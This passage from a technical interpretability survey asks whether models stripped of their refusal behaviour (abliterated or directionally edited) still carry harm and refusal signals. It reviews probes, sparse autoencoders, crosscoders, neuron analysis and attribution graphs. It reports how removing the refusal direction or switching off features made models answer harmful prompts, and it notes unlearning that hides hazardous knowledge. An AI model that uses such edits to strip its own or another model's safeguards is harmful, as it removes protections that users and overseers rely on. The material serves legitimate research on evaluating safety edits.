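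A nonlinear probe doesn't fully solve the problem. If it fails, the information may still be present but harder to recover. Simai and colleagues find that existing nonlinear erasure methods leave this uncertain. They propose a network that compresses each activation into a version statistically independent of the attribute being erased, and that can rebuild the original from this version and the attribute. Their guarantee of complete erasure requires exact independence and perfect reconstruction, which training only approximates. If the probe succeeds, the result is also hard to interpret, because the probe may compute harmfulness from details that the model itself never combines.

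The theorem also says nothing about prompts, layers or token positions other than the ones where the averages are equal.

### Harm detection after refusal is removed

Llorente-Saguer's main experiment tested fresh harm probes on 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. They included a base, a chat and an abliterated version from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3). For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction on 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary instructions. The test set had 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, some of them from collections not used in the fitting. One of these collections, XSTest, consists of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

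Base models have no chat template, so the main experiment used raw prompts. It pooled each prompt into one vector by taking the highest value of each residual stream entry across all tokens. It then adjusted the direction to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones as often as possible.

Across the 12 models, the average AUROC was 0.982, and the probes caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Llorente-Saguer reports that the abliterated models' AUROCs were within 0.003 of the chat models'. The scores for individual models show slightly larger gaps:

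| Family | AUROC, chat model | AUROC, abliterated | Caught at 1% false alarms, chat model | Caught at 1% false alarms, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 83.4% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 79.4% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 76.6% | 74.2% |

The largest AUROC gap is 0.007, or 0.014 with a simpler difference-of-means direction, both in Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5's detection rate fell more noticeably, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. Whether or not that fall is real, deleting the refusal direction from the weights did little damage to the harm signal in these small models. Larger versions of Qwen3.5, up to 9 billion parameters, also scored between 0.98 and 0.99.

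Harm probes also had AUROCs between 0.970 and 0.987 on the base models, which had not yet had the chat training that normally teaches refusal. If a harm probe works that well before a model has learned to refuse, its success after an edit isn't evidence that a refusal mechanism survived.

Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation from the prompts before fitting anything. These scores would have meant much less without that step, because every harmful prompt in the collection used for fitting ended in a full stop and almost none of the ordinary instructions did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark separated the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99.

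### Removing the direction and fitting again

Another experiment in the same paper tested how much harm information depends on the refusal direction. In the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer took the difference of means at the last template token, projected it out of the recorded activations, and fitted a new harm probe. Llorente-Saguer then repeated this at the same layer, removing the same direction from activations pooled over the raw prompt.

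| Model | Last token, before | Last token, after | Pooled prompt, before | Pooled prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.988 | 0.802 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.999 | 0.601 | 0.981 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.994 | 0.729 | 0.991 | 0.981 |

At the last token, AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40. On the pooled prompts it changed by at most 0.010. One researcher could report that removing the refusal direction destroys much of the harm signal, another that it destroys almost none, and both would have run the test properly. (The size of the drop at the last token is uncertain. Elsewhere the paper reports what appears to be the same test with higher scores after removal, 0.813 for Llama and 0.788 for Gemma.)

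The last-token scores could stay above 0.5 after the projection because it made the averages equal only for the 200 fitting prompts. Most of the test prompts came from other collections, or from other parts of the collections used for fitting. The refitting method also optimises ranking, which the theorem doesn't cover.

An AUROC of 0.5 is probably too low a benchmark here. Llorente-Saguer reverses any unsupervised direction that scores below 0.5, and under this rule a random direction scored between 0.60 and 0.74 on the pooled prompts of the four chat models. New probes fitted after the pooled prompts' own difference of means was removed scored between 0.52 and 0.68, no better overall than a random direction on the intact activations. The last-token scores after removal may therefore reflect less harm information than they seem to.

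The near-perfect scores on pooled prompts show that harm information exists somewhere in the prompt's activations, but not that it reaches the position that determines how the model answers. The pooled vector combines the highest values from different tokens, and no layer of the model receives it.

### Harm and refusal are separate signals

Zhao and colleagues studied what Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B represent at each of these positions. They concentrated on harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones it had refused. For each request, they checked whether the activation was more similar to the average for refused harmful requests or to the average for answered harmless ones.

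At the last token of the request, the activations for answered harmful requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests, so the activations grouped by harm. At the last template token, they were closer to those for answered harmless requests, so the activations grouped by refusal. The same switch occurred for refused harmless requests. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

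Zhao and colleagues then tested the two signals causally. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and required it to reply "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests the right reply is "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal. When they added the harm direction to Qwen2's activations, the reply tended to change to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", so only the harm direction had changed the model's judgement of the request.

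The harm and refusal signals are still connected in an ordinary chat model. Adding the harm direction at the ninth layer of Llama 3 made the model refuse 94% of harmless instructions, compared with 100% for the refusal direction at its best layer. The harm direction was much less effective in the other two models. Removing refusal could cut this connection, and a harm probe placed before the cut would be unaffected.

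The harm signal survives more reliably in some models than in others when they accept a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from this signal and applied it to harmful requests that the unedited models had answered. It flagged 93.9% of them in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2, perhaps because the requests that the newer models answer are less clearly harmful. Whatever the reason, the common summary that a model "knows" a request is harmful and answers it anyway fits Llama 2 much better than the other two.

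These results suggest probing an edited model at both the end of the request and the end of the template. If a probe can read harm at the first position but not the second, that is consistent with a model that has kept its harm signal and lost its refusal signal. However, if a directional edit was fitted at the end of the template, the edit itself may make the probe fail there, for the reason given by Belrose and colleagues' theorem.

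### Readable information that the model doesn't use

Falcon-Mamba's step size reveals harm but does not control refusal, which stayed the same when the researchers held the step size constant. Similarly, at the block output, the direction their detector used identified harm well, but amplifying it did not control refusal, while amplifying the difference of means did.

Research on other behaviours has found the same gap. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied how a Gemma model makes risky choices after a gain or loss. A linear readout identified whether the gain or loss had been realised, even on prompts unlike the ones used to build it. But steering the model along the readout's direction did not reliably change its choices.

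*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that a decoded direction affected behaviour, but in the opposite way to what the decoding suggested. The paper examines a stage in the training of a 160-million-parameter language model at which the model does worse than chance on a task involving repeated words. A linear decoder could tell repeated from non-repeated cases, so the direction it used looked like the cause of the errors. Removing that direction should then have helped, but it consistently made the model worse, and control directions did not have the same effect.

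Amnesic probing is a general method for checking whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers erase the information from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, set out the steps using BERT, an older language model, and grammatical information such as parts of speech:

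1. Train a probe to confirm that the information is present, erase it, and check that the probe now fails.
2. Measure how much worse the model predicts words after the erasure.
3. Remove the same number of random directions and compare the damage.
4. Give the model the correct labels and see whether its performance returns.

The third step exposed a problem with a popular method called INLP, which trains a classifier, removes the direction it used, and repeats. To erase detailed parts of speech, INLP removed 765 directions, and BERT's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 14.6%. Removing 765 random directions lowered it further, to 4.9%, so the first drop can't be attributed to the loss of part-of-speech information. Erasing the same information with differences of means took only 45 directions. This lowered accuracy to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%, which is good evidence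 that BERT had been using the information.

In the fourth step, accuracy rose to about 97% once the model had the correct labels. The original accuracy was 94.1%, so the labels may have added more information than the erasure removed.

The same logic applies to deleting the refusal direction. The step most often missing from reports on edited models is the comparison with random directions. That comparison also needs a measure of behaviour, because a probe can stay perfectly accurate while the model's behaviour changes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* trained fresh probes for moral content before and after its single-layer weight edit, and their accuracy was 1.0 both times in all three models. Yet one of those models, Llama, became clearly less accurate in its moral judgements after the edit. Either the information survived and Llama used it less well, or the probe's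 task was too easy to detect partial damage.

### A probe result that its authors withdrew

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* describes an error that could easily occur in work on edited models. The paper tests whether models still represent harm when a request is written in disguised characters. A harm direction fitted on the plain-text versions of the requests and applied to the disguised versions separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models tested.

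They had fitted and tested the probe on the same requests, which was a problem because a model that can read the disguised text has similar activations for the disguised and plain versions of a request. The probe could therefore succeed by recognising individual requests from the fitting data. When they tested it on requests held out of the fitting, the AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, and they withdrew the result.

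A probe trained on the original model can also succeed on the edited model by recognising prompts from its training set, because the two models' activations for the same prompt are often close. Researchers should test on new prompts even when the probe wasn't trained on the edited model's activations.

The paper's other checks did not catch the reuse of requests. One check tested whether the probe scored higher with the real labels than with randomly shuffled ones, and 14 of 15 disguises passed. Another compared the scores with those from disguises the models could not read at all, where any apparent signal had to come from something other than the meaning. Only two disguises passed, but this check couldn't reveal the reuse either, because the probe has little chance of recognising the request behind a disguise the model can't read.

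### Controls for a probe claim

Shuffling the labels is still worth doing because it shows how high a probe can score when the labels are unrelated to the prompts, but it can't identify what the probe has detected. If harmful prompts are longer than harmless ones, a probe that measures only length will still score higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones. In the test set used in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654.

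A surface-only baseline deals with this more directly. The researcher trains a classifier on length, punctuation or vocabulary alone, and counts only the probe's improvement over that classifier. *False Sense of Security* (2025) shows how much of a probe's score can come from such cues. A probe trained on a standard set of harmful prompts and a set of ordinary ones was 100% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 27.5% on cleaned prompts that controlled for surface patterns. The paper attributes the original score to trigger words and to the way the prompts phrased their instructions.

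The topics of the harmful and harmless prompts need to match as well. If the harmful prompts are about weapons and the harmless ones about cooking, a probe can succeed by detecting weapons. The Falcon-Mamba study built both sets from shared templates and matched their length, which left surface cues almost useless. It also tested the probe on whole categories of harm held out from training. The probe scored 0.95 on average across eight held-out categories, but only 0.78 on the hardest one. A probe may generalise to new prompts and still do poorly on a new kind of harm.

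None of these controls separates harm from refusal. That requires prompts on which the two disagree, such as harmless prompts that the original model refused. A researcher could collect these and similar harmless prompts that the original model answered, then train a new probe on the edited model's activations to tell the two groups apart. Since all the prompts are harmless, the harm signal should be little help. If the probe succeeds, the edited model still carries information that used to go with refusal, although this might only be the alarming wording that triggered the original refusals. Matching the wording between the groups makes this less likely but leaves fewer usable prompts, and the probe could then fail just because it had too little training data.

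## What does it show when refusal features in a sparse autoencoder fall silent?

Researchers can't train a new refusal probe on a model that no longer refuses, but they can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns its features from activations without labels. They identify the refusal features in the original model, where refusals are plentiful, and check whether those features activate in the edited model. If the features stay at zero, this shows only that they did not reach their thresholds on the prompts tested. The refusal signal may survive in a form that the SAE's dictionary splits up differently or misses.

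### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder gives each feature i a score for the activation x, sᵢ = wᵢ · x + cᵢ, and sets most of the scores to zero. The result is the sparse code, a long list of amounts a₁, a₂, … of which only a few are above zero. The decoder has one vector vᵢ for each feature and adds these vectors up in those amounts:

x̂ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b

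Here b is a constant vector. The reconstruction residual is the part that the sum misses, ε = x − x̂. Training makes ε small on a large body of text while keeping the code sparse. (Attribution graphs usually rely on a relative of the SAE, the transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input.)

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary has far more features than the activation has entries. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B with eight times as many features as the residual stream has entries.

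Dictionaries differ in how they set scores to zero. Some use JumpReLU, which zeroes every score below a learned threshold, so a silent feature may have scored just below it. Others use TopK, which keeps only the k highest scores, so a feature can fall silent because other features' scores rose.

In a small example, the activation has three entries and the dictionary has two features, refusal with v = (1, 0, 0) and weapons with v = (0, 1, 0). The encoder uses the same two vectors, the constants are zero, and scores below 1 become 0.

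| Model | Activation | Sparse code | Reconstruction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2) | (3, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Edited | (0.9, 2, 3) | (0, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | (0.9, 0, 3) |

The refusal feature drops from 3 to 0, but 0.9 of what it measured is still in the activation. The third entry, for which the dictionary has no feature, has tripled. If later layers can use either of these, the model may still refuse. One warning sign here is that the residual rises from 7% of the activation's squared length in the original model to 71% in the edited one.

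### How a feature comes to be called a refusal feature

One way to label a feature is to have a person or a language model describe the passages on which it fires most strongly. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) labeled its refusal features using a single example, a request for hacking instructions followed by a refusal. It looked for features that fired often and strongly on the refusal's tokens, and chose one each for Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B.

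A refusal feature may track the wording of refusals rather than the decision to refuse. Such a feature falls silent when the edited model answers a request, because the model writes no refusal text to activate it, so the silence adds no evidence beyond the output itself. Researchers can check for this by feeding the same refusal text to the original and edited models. If the feature activates equally in both, the edit left it intact.

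Another way is to choose features whose decoder vectors are close to the refusal direction r̂. A directional edit then removes the same direction that was used to choose the features. Removing r̂ from an activation x lowers a feature's score by (wᵢ · r̂)(r̂ · x). If the feature's encoder vector wᵢ lies exactly along r̂, only the constant cᵢ is left, and the feature falls silent as automatically as the projection falls to zero. The overlap is usually much smaller. In Yeo and colleagues' models, the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.23 for refusal features and 0.19 for harm features, though the encoder vectors can differ. A directional edit would lower the scores of such features, but not necessarily to zero.

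The most informative test of a refusal feature is to change its activity and see whether refusal changes. Features that merely fire on harmful prompts often fail this test. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) switched off features that fired on several tokens of a harmful prompt. At best, this made Gemma 2 2B answer 10% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 8B answer 7%. With features chosen for their causal effect, Gemma answered 33% and Llama 70%. Switching off the same number of random active features made Gemma answer five of the 861 prompts and Llama none.

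The causal features' descriptions were often unhelpful. In both models, most seemed to be about programming or punctuation. Prakash and colleagues also sorted Llama's features into types of harm by the prompts that activated them, then asked three people to sort them using the features' descriptions and top examples. The majority choice matched the activation-based label only 13.4% of the time. Anyone who claims that "the refusal features" are silent therefore needs to state which test identified them as refusal features.

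Even a well-described refusal feature may respond to only one kind of refusal. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes a feature in the unedited Gemma 2 2B chat model that fires strongly on a remark about disliking French people but stays at exactly zero on a question about building a bomb. A silent feature on a bomb prompt after an edit is therefore meaningful only if the same feature fired on that prompt before the edit.

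### From harm features to refusal features

Yeo and colleagues looked for causal features in seven categories of harmful request, including fraud and physical harm. Seven features in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama 3.1 8B appeared in every category. Suppressing the shared features stopped refusals much more often than suppressing category-specific ones, so the researchers call the shared ones refusal features and the others harm features. The division is imperfect, since one of Llama's refusal features is described as being about violence and the consequences of conflict, and another as being about whether a product is safe and suitable to use.

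They then suppressed the harm features and measured the refusal features at the template tokens, where the refusal features are most active. For comparison, they suppressed a random set with 100 times as many features.

| Model | Fall in refusal features' activity, harm features suppressed | Same, random features suppressed | Fall in probability of opening with "I", harm features suppressed | Same, random features suppressed |
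|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

So the refusal features depend partly on the harm features, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the two signals are separate but connected. The intervention pushed the harm features below zero, to values the encoder never produces, so only setting them to zero might have had a smaller effect.

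In an edited model, both the harm features and the refusal features are therefore worth measuring. If the harm features still fire but the refusal features don't, the edit has probably broken something between them. If neither set fires, the refusal features may have lost only their input, so the measurement doesn't show whether they would still work if that input were restored.

Refusal features also carry information that a harm probe misses, which is probably the best argument for using SAE features. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests reworded to sound innocent with plain versions that the models refused. When a model answered the reworded request, its refusal features were 73% less active than on the plain version in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama. When it still refused, they were only 18% and 10% less active. A classifier using only the refusal features could tell the answered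 requests from plain harmful ones 86% of the time in Gemma and 75% in Llama. An ordinary probe on the full activation was right only 68% and 51% of the time, because it tended to classify everything as harmful.

Llama answered these requests with its refusal features still at about 60% of their usual level, so refusal can stop without these features falling silent.

### Features that come on when others are switched off

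Prakash and colleagues found that 77 of the 110 causal features they had listed for Llama, and 1,656 of the 2,538 for Gemma, were inactive on the prompts for which they were supposed to matter. When they dropped these features from the list and repeated the test, the number of prompts answered fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Switching off a feature that stays at zero changes nothing, so they conclude that the inactive features became active once the others were switched off, and took over part of their function. Interpretability researchers call this the hydra effect.

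If they are right, a list of features that fire during the original model's refusals will leave out the reserve features. An edited model could then refuse some prompts through features that nobody measured.

The evidence for reserves in Llama is weaker than it looks. When the active features were switched off, 74% of Llama's redundant features came on at template markers, about 97% of them at the marker that opens the text. Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so the activation at the opening marker is the same for every request, and the features there can't have been responding to the harm in the request. They may have been reacting to the disturbance from switching off the other features. Yeo and colleagues left the opening marker out of their analysis because its activations are abnormally large.

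Gemma's redundant features activated on a wider range of tokens, with the opening marker accounting for 16% of the activity. The researchers also amplified the redundant features in both models while asking harmless questions. Gemma's responses described meditation as potentially harmful. At higher settings, they described it as illegal, and Gemma refused to answer. Llama produced garbled sentences containing the word "no". These results make a real reserve mechanism fairly plausible in Gemma but leave it uncertain in Llama.

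Some of the redundancy may come from the dictionary rather than the model. The Gemma results used a public collection of dictionaries called Gemma Scope, and the Llama results used another, Llama Scope. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared such collections using simple features that each respond to a single word. Deleting a feature from Gemma Scope tended to do lasting damage to the model's prediction of that word. After a deletion from Llama Scope, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96 to 98% of the time. They attribute the difference to how the dictionaries were trained, because it also appeared in comparisons on the same base model. Refusal features are much more complicated than single-word features, so the same problem could easily affect them.

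### Missing, split and absorbed features

Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that their short lists may leave out relevant features. They searched only among features close to one refusal direction, and refusal may have several. Prakash and colleagues switched off a much longer list of features in Gemma, and the model still refused about two thirds of the harmful prompts.

A list of refusal features can pass a causal test and still be incomplete. Prakash and colleagues later added more than 400 features to Llama's list. Switching off only the added features made Llama answer 330 of 372 prompts, so switching off either of two largely different sets could stop refusal. Someone who found one set silent would therefore learn little about the other.

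The number of features a concept is spread over can also depend on the size of the dictionary. In a small dictionary, a single feature may fire on all refusals. A larger dictionary may split it into narrower features, such as one for refusing medical questions and another for refusing to write malware. A researcher who measures only one of these can find it silent while the rest are active.

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists but is inactive on some prompts where it should fire. Suppose g is a unit vector for refusal, h is a perpendicular unit vector for weapons, and an activation contains g + h. The dictionary can represent it with two features in amounts of 1 each, or with one combined feature along (g + h)/√2 in an amount of √2. Both reconstruct it perfectly, but the second uses one active feature instead of two and a total amount of about 1.41 instead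 of 2, so training for sparsity favours it. The general refusal feature is then zero on weapons requests, although the projection onto g is still 1. If an edit changes which concepts appear together, a feature may become inactive for this reason alone.

Training a sparse autoencoder again from a different random seed gives a largely different set of features. Prakash and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found an overlap of only about 30%.

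### A dictionary made for another model

An SAE trained on the original model has encoder vectors and thresholds fitted to that model's activations. When researchers apply it to an edited model, each feature works like a probe trained before the edit, but with a threshold. Llorente-Saguer found that the harm direction turned by 42° when Llama 3.2 1B lost its refusal direction, and that a probe trained before the edit still worked well. A feature with a threshold might not, because if its direction turned by the same angle, its score would fall to cos 42°, or 74%, of its original value. A score of 1.2 would fall to 0.89, and a feature with a threshold of 1 would then read zero.

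In many studies, the sparse autoencoder was trained on a different model from the one being studied, even before any edit. The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope autoencoders learned their features from base models, which had no chat training, but Yeo and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues both applied them to chat models. To check how much this mattered, Yeo and colleagues trained five of the Gemma autoencoders further on chat conversations.

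They used a common quality score, the recovered loss:

(L₀ − L) / (L₀ − L*)

L* is the model's normal prediction loss, L is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, and L₀ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. A perfect dictionary scores 1. On Gemma's own answers, the base-model dictionaries scored 0.98 or 0.99, and the retrained ones scored 1.00. Yeo and colleagues reasonably concluded that the base-model dictionaries were good enough for their purpose.

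They also measured how well the dictionaries reproduced the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the direction and its reconstruction was 0.86 for the base-model dictionary and 0.98 after retraining. Even with the best possible rescaling, a similarity of 0.86 means that 1 − 0.86², or 26%, of the direction's squared length is missing, compared with 4% at 0.98. So a dictionary can score 0.98 on recovered loss and still miss a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. High recovered-loss scores are easy to reach because the baseline is deleting the activation altogether, which raises the loss enormously. On harmful prompts, some scores were above 1 because the reconstruction gave a lower loss than the real activation.

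These studies include no comparable test on a model that has lost its refusals. The mismatch could be smaller there, since a directional edit changes a model much less than chat training does, but this would have to be measured.

### What the residual can carry

When researchers switch off a feature, they normally add the reconstruction residual back unchanged, as Prakash and colleagues did in all their tests. This keeps the SAE's errors from affecting the model, but it also preserves any refusal signal in the residual, which could explain some of the refusals that remained in Gemma. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that a suppressed behaviour could return, mostly through the residual, while the chosen features stayed fixed.

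### Dictionaries trained on two models at once

A crosscoder is a dictionary that covers two models together. For each input, it computes one sparse code and uses it to reconstruct both models' activations, with a separate decoder vector for each model. If the code is f₁, f₂, …, the two reconstructions are

x̂ᴬ = f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + … + bᴬ

x̂ᴮ = f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + … + bᴮ

This seems ideal for comparing an original model A with an edited model B. If a refusal feature's decoder vector is long in A but has length zero in B, B appears to no longer have the feature.

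Minder and colleagues tested this kind of inference on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most were also in the base model. The errors come from the crosscoder's sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's activation by the sum of its two decoder vectors' lengths.

The penalty can shrink a decoder vector to zero even though the model has the feature, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has activity 1 and its true contribution in model B has length s. A decoder vector of length d then adds (s − d)² to the reconstruction error and λd to the penalty. The sum is smallest when d = s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a contribution of 3 gets a vector of length 2.5, and one of 0.4 gets no vector. An edit that weakened refusal from 3 to 0.4 would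 therefore look like complete removal, and the missing information would end up in model B's residual.

They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses different features for the same concept in the two models. At activity 1, one shared feature with decoder vectors of length 1 in both models adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, each with a vector of length 1 in only one model, also add 2 in total. Because the penalty is the same, a refusal signal present in both models may appear as one feature exclusive to A and another exclusive to B.

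Latent Scaling checks for both problems by measuring how well a feature that seems exclusive to one model explains the other model's activations. For each model, it finds the multiplier β that brings the feature's contribution closest to the activations. It then divides the other model's β by the first model's. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is exclusive, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. The ratio reveals shrinkage when computed on the residual alone, and decoupling when computed on the reconstruction.

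They also propose training with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty on length with a fixed number of active features per batch of inputs. Training then no longer pushes weak decoder vectors to zero, and the limit discourages learning two separate features where one shared feature would do, because the pair uses two of the allowed places. Most features that looked exclusive in this version passed the check.

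To test whether the exclusive features mattered, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how much this closed the gap to the real chat model's predictions. Over the first nine tokens they scored, the half of the BatchTopK features that looked most exclusive closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the features that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest.

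The repaired crosscoder still misses a lot. Adding all its features closed 78% of the gap over those early tokens but only 59% over whole answers, where adding the residual closed slightly more. The higher figure for early tokens is somewhat reassuring for work on refusal, because a model usually starts to refuse in its first few words.

A change aimed only at refusal might also be too small for a crosscoder to detect. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that standard crosscoders, including BatchTopK ones, use their limited capacity for features that both models share and leave out small changes from narrow training, which contribute little to the reconstruction error. Their version adds a term to the training loss for the difference between the two models' activations, and it found features with causal effects in ten specially trained models. So even if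 an ordinary crosscoder shows no refusal feature unique to the original model, the edit may still have changed refusal.

### Making a silence claim stronger

The easiest improvement is to report the residual's share of the activation, ‖ε‖²/‖x‖², for both models on the same harmful prompts and at the same tokens. An average over ordinary text is not enough, as the 0.86 similarity shows. If the share is much higher in the edited model, the silent features can't be interpreted until someone has examined the residual. One way to do this is to compute the difference between the mean residuals on harmful and harmless prompts.

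Retraining the dictionary on the edited model removes the mismatch but makes it harder to match features to those in the original dictionary. Two dictionaries for the same model can share only 30% of their features, so the lack of a matching refusal feature is weak evidence that the refusal mechanism is gone. A better test is to amplify likely candidates from the new dictionary on harmless prompts and see whether any of them makes the edited model refuse. It also helps to use several dictionaries with different sizes and training recipes. If refusal features stop activating in all of them, feature splitting and absorption become much less likely explanations.

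A researcher could also run a causal test by setting the silent features in the edited model back to their original levels on harmful prompts. Yeo and colleagues did something similar in the original models, where they caused refusals of harmless instructions by setting the refusal features to a fixed level. If refusals return, the later layers can still turn these features into a refusal, and the model lost the input to them. However, a feature can also steer behaviour without being what the model normally uses. If refusals don't return, the later layers may be damaged, or the list may contain too few features to restore refusal.

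### Reading neurons directly

Some of these problems disappear if researchers read the model's own neurons, the individual units inside each MLP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) also found that they are sparse, and that they can be described concisely. These results challenge the view, long held by most of the field, that neurons are too hard to interpret because a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs.

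*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. In the companion piece, *Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base models. Most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to delete hazardous knowledge, seemed to hide it instead.

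Neurons work well for before-and-after comparisons because they need no separate dictionary. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of the original model is still neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of the edited one. An MLP's output is also exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions (plus a constant in some models), so there is no reconstruction error. But neurons don't cover what attention adds to the residual stream.

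A neuron's output is its activity multiplied by a vector stored in the weights, and a directional edit changes that vector. A neuron that used to push the model towards refusal could therefore fire as strongly as before but no longer write anything along the refusal direction. Researchers who compare neurons across such an edit need to compare these vectors as well as the activity.

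## Can an attribution graph show that the refusal pathway is missing?

An attribution graph can't show on its own that the refusal pathway is missing. It traces what contributed to one output token on one prompt, so when an edited model complies, the graph can easily leave out a refusal pathway that still exists. If the pathway does appear in a graph, that is better evidence that it exists, provided that changing it in the real model has the effect the graph predicts.

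### How researchers build the graph

Anthropic's method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail, begins by replacing the model's MLPs with a transcoder, the relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts MLP outputs. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If aᵏ lists the feature activities at layer k, and Wᵏ→ˡ holds the vectors those features write to layer l, the predicted MLP output at layer l is

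ŷˡ = W¹→ˡa¹ + W²→ˡa² + … + Wˡ→ˡaˡ

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model, has 30 million features. About 235 of them are active at a typical token, and the normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

Next, the researchers freeze attention. They record how much each token position draws on each earlier one while the model runs on the prompt, then treat these attention patterns as constants.

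The replacement model also includes error nodes, which hold the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. With these errors added, it reproduces every activation and the final output exactly. The error nodes guarantee this match on the prompt being studied, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoder works the way the MLPs do.

With attention fixed, the connection between any two features is linear. The edge from a source s to a target t is

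E = a × w

where a is the source's activity and w is how much one unit of that activity adds to the target's input. The target's total input, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges.

To trace influence back from an output token, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge (or set negative edges to zero) and scale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. If M is the resulting table of edges, the influence of each node on each other node over paths of any length is

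B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

M² covers the two-step paths, M³ the three-step paths, and so on.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is to prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. In one example, a loose setting kept 236 nodes and the default setting kept 55. The completeness score, which is the share of the input to the important nodes that the remaining features account for, was 0.87 with the loose setting and 0.70 with the default.

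### A refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., March 2025) applies this method to a refusal. The researchers asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku refuses, although it will write an advertisement for either product alone. Its refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so the researchers traced back from the "I".

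The graph contained a path from the names of the two chemicals to features for the dangers of mixing them, then to features for harmful requests, then to features for the assistant refusing, and finally to features for saying "I" in a refusal. Features for conversations between a human and an assistant also contributed. The graph also contained features for warning the user, but the assistant and refusal features inhibited them.

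Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the real model and reading its most likely answer:

| Suppressed features | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Something closer to a public safety notice |
| Conversation between human and assistant | An immediate warning instead of the usual refusal |

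The third answer supports the part of the graph in which the assistant and refusal features hold back a warning. The first answer is the most relevant to edited models. Suppressing the knowledge of the danger also made the refusal features less active, because they had lost their input. A graph of that answer could lack a refusal path even though the researchers had not changed any later step of the refusal mechanism.

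Graphs for 200 other harmful prompts shared several dozen influential features, so parts of the mechanism probably recur across refusals. But Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Given that success rate on an unedited model, it would not be surprising to find no refusal path in an edited one.

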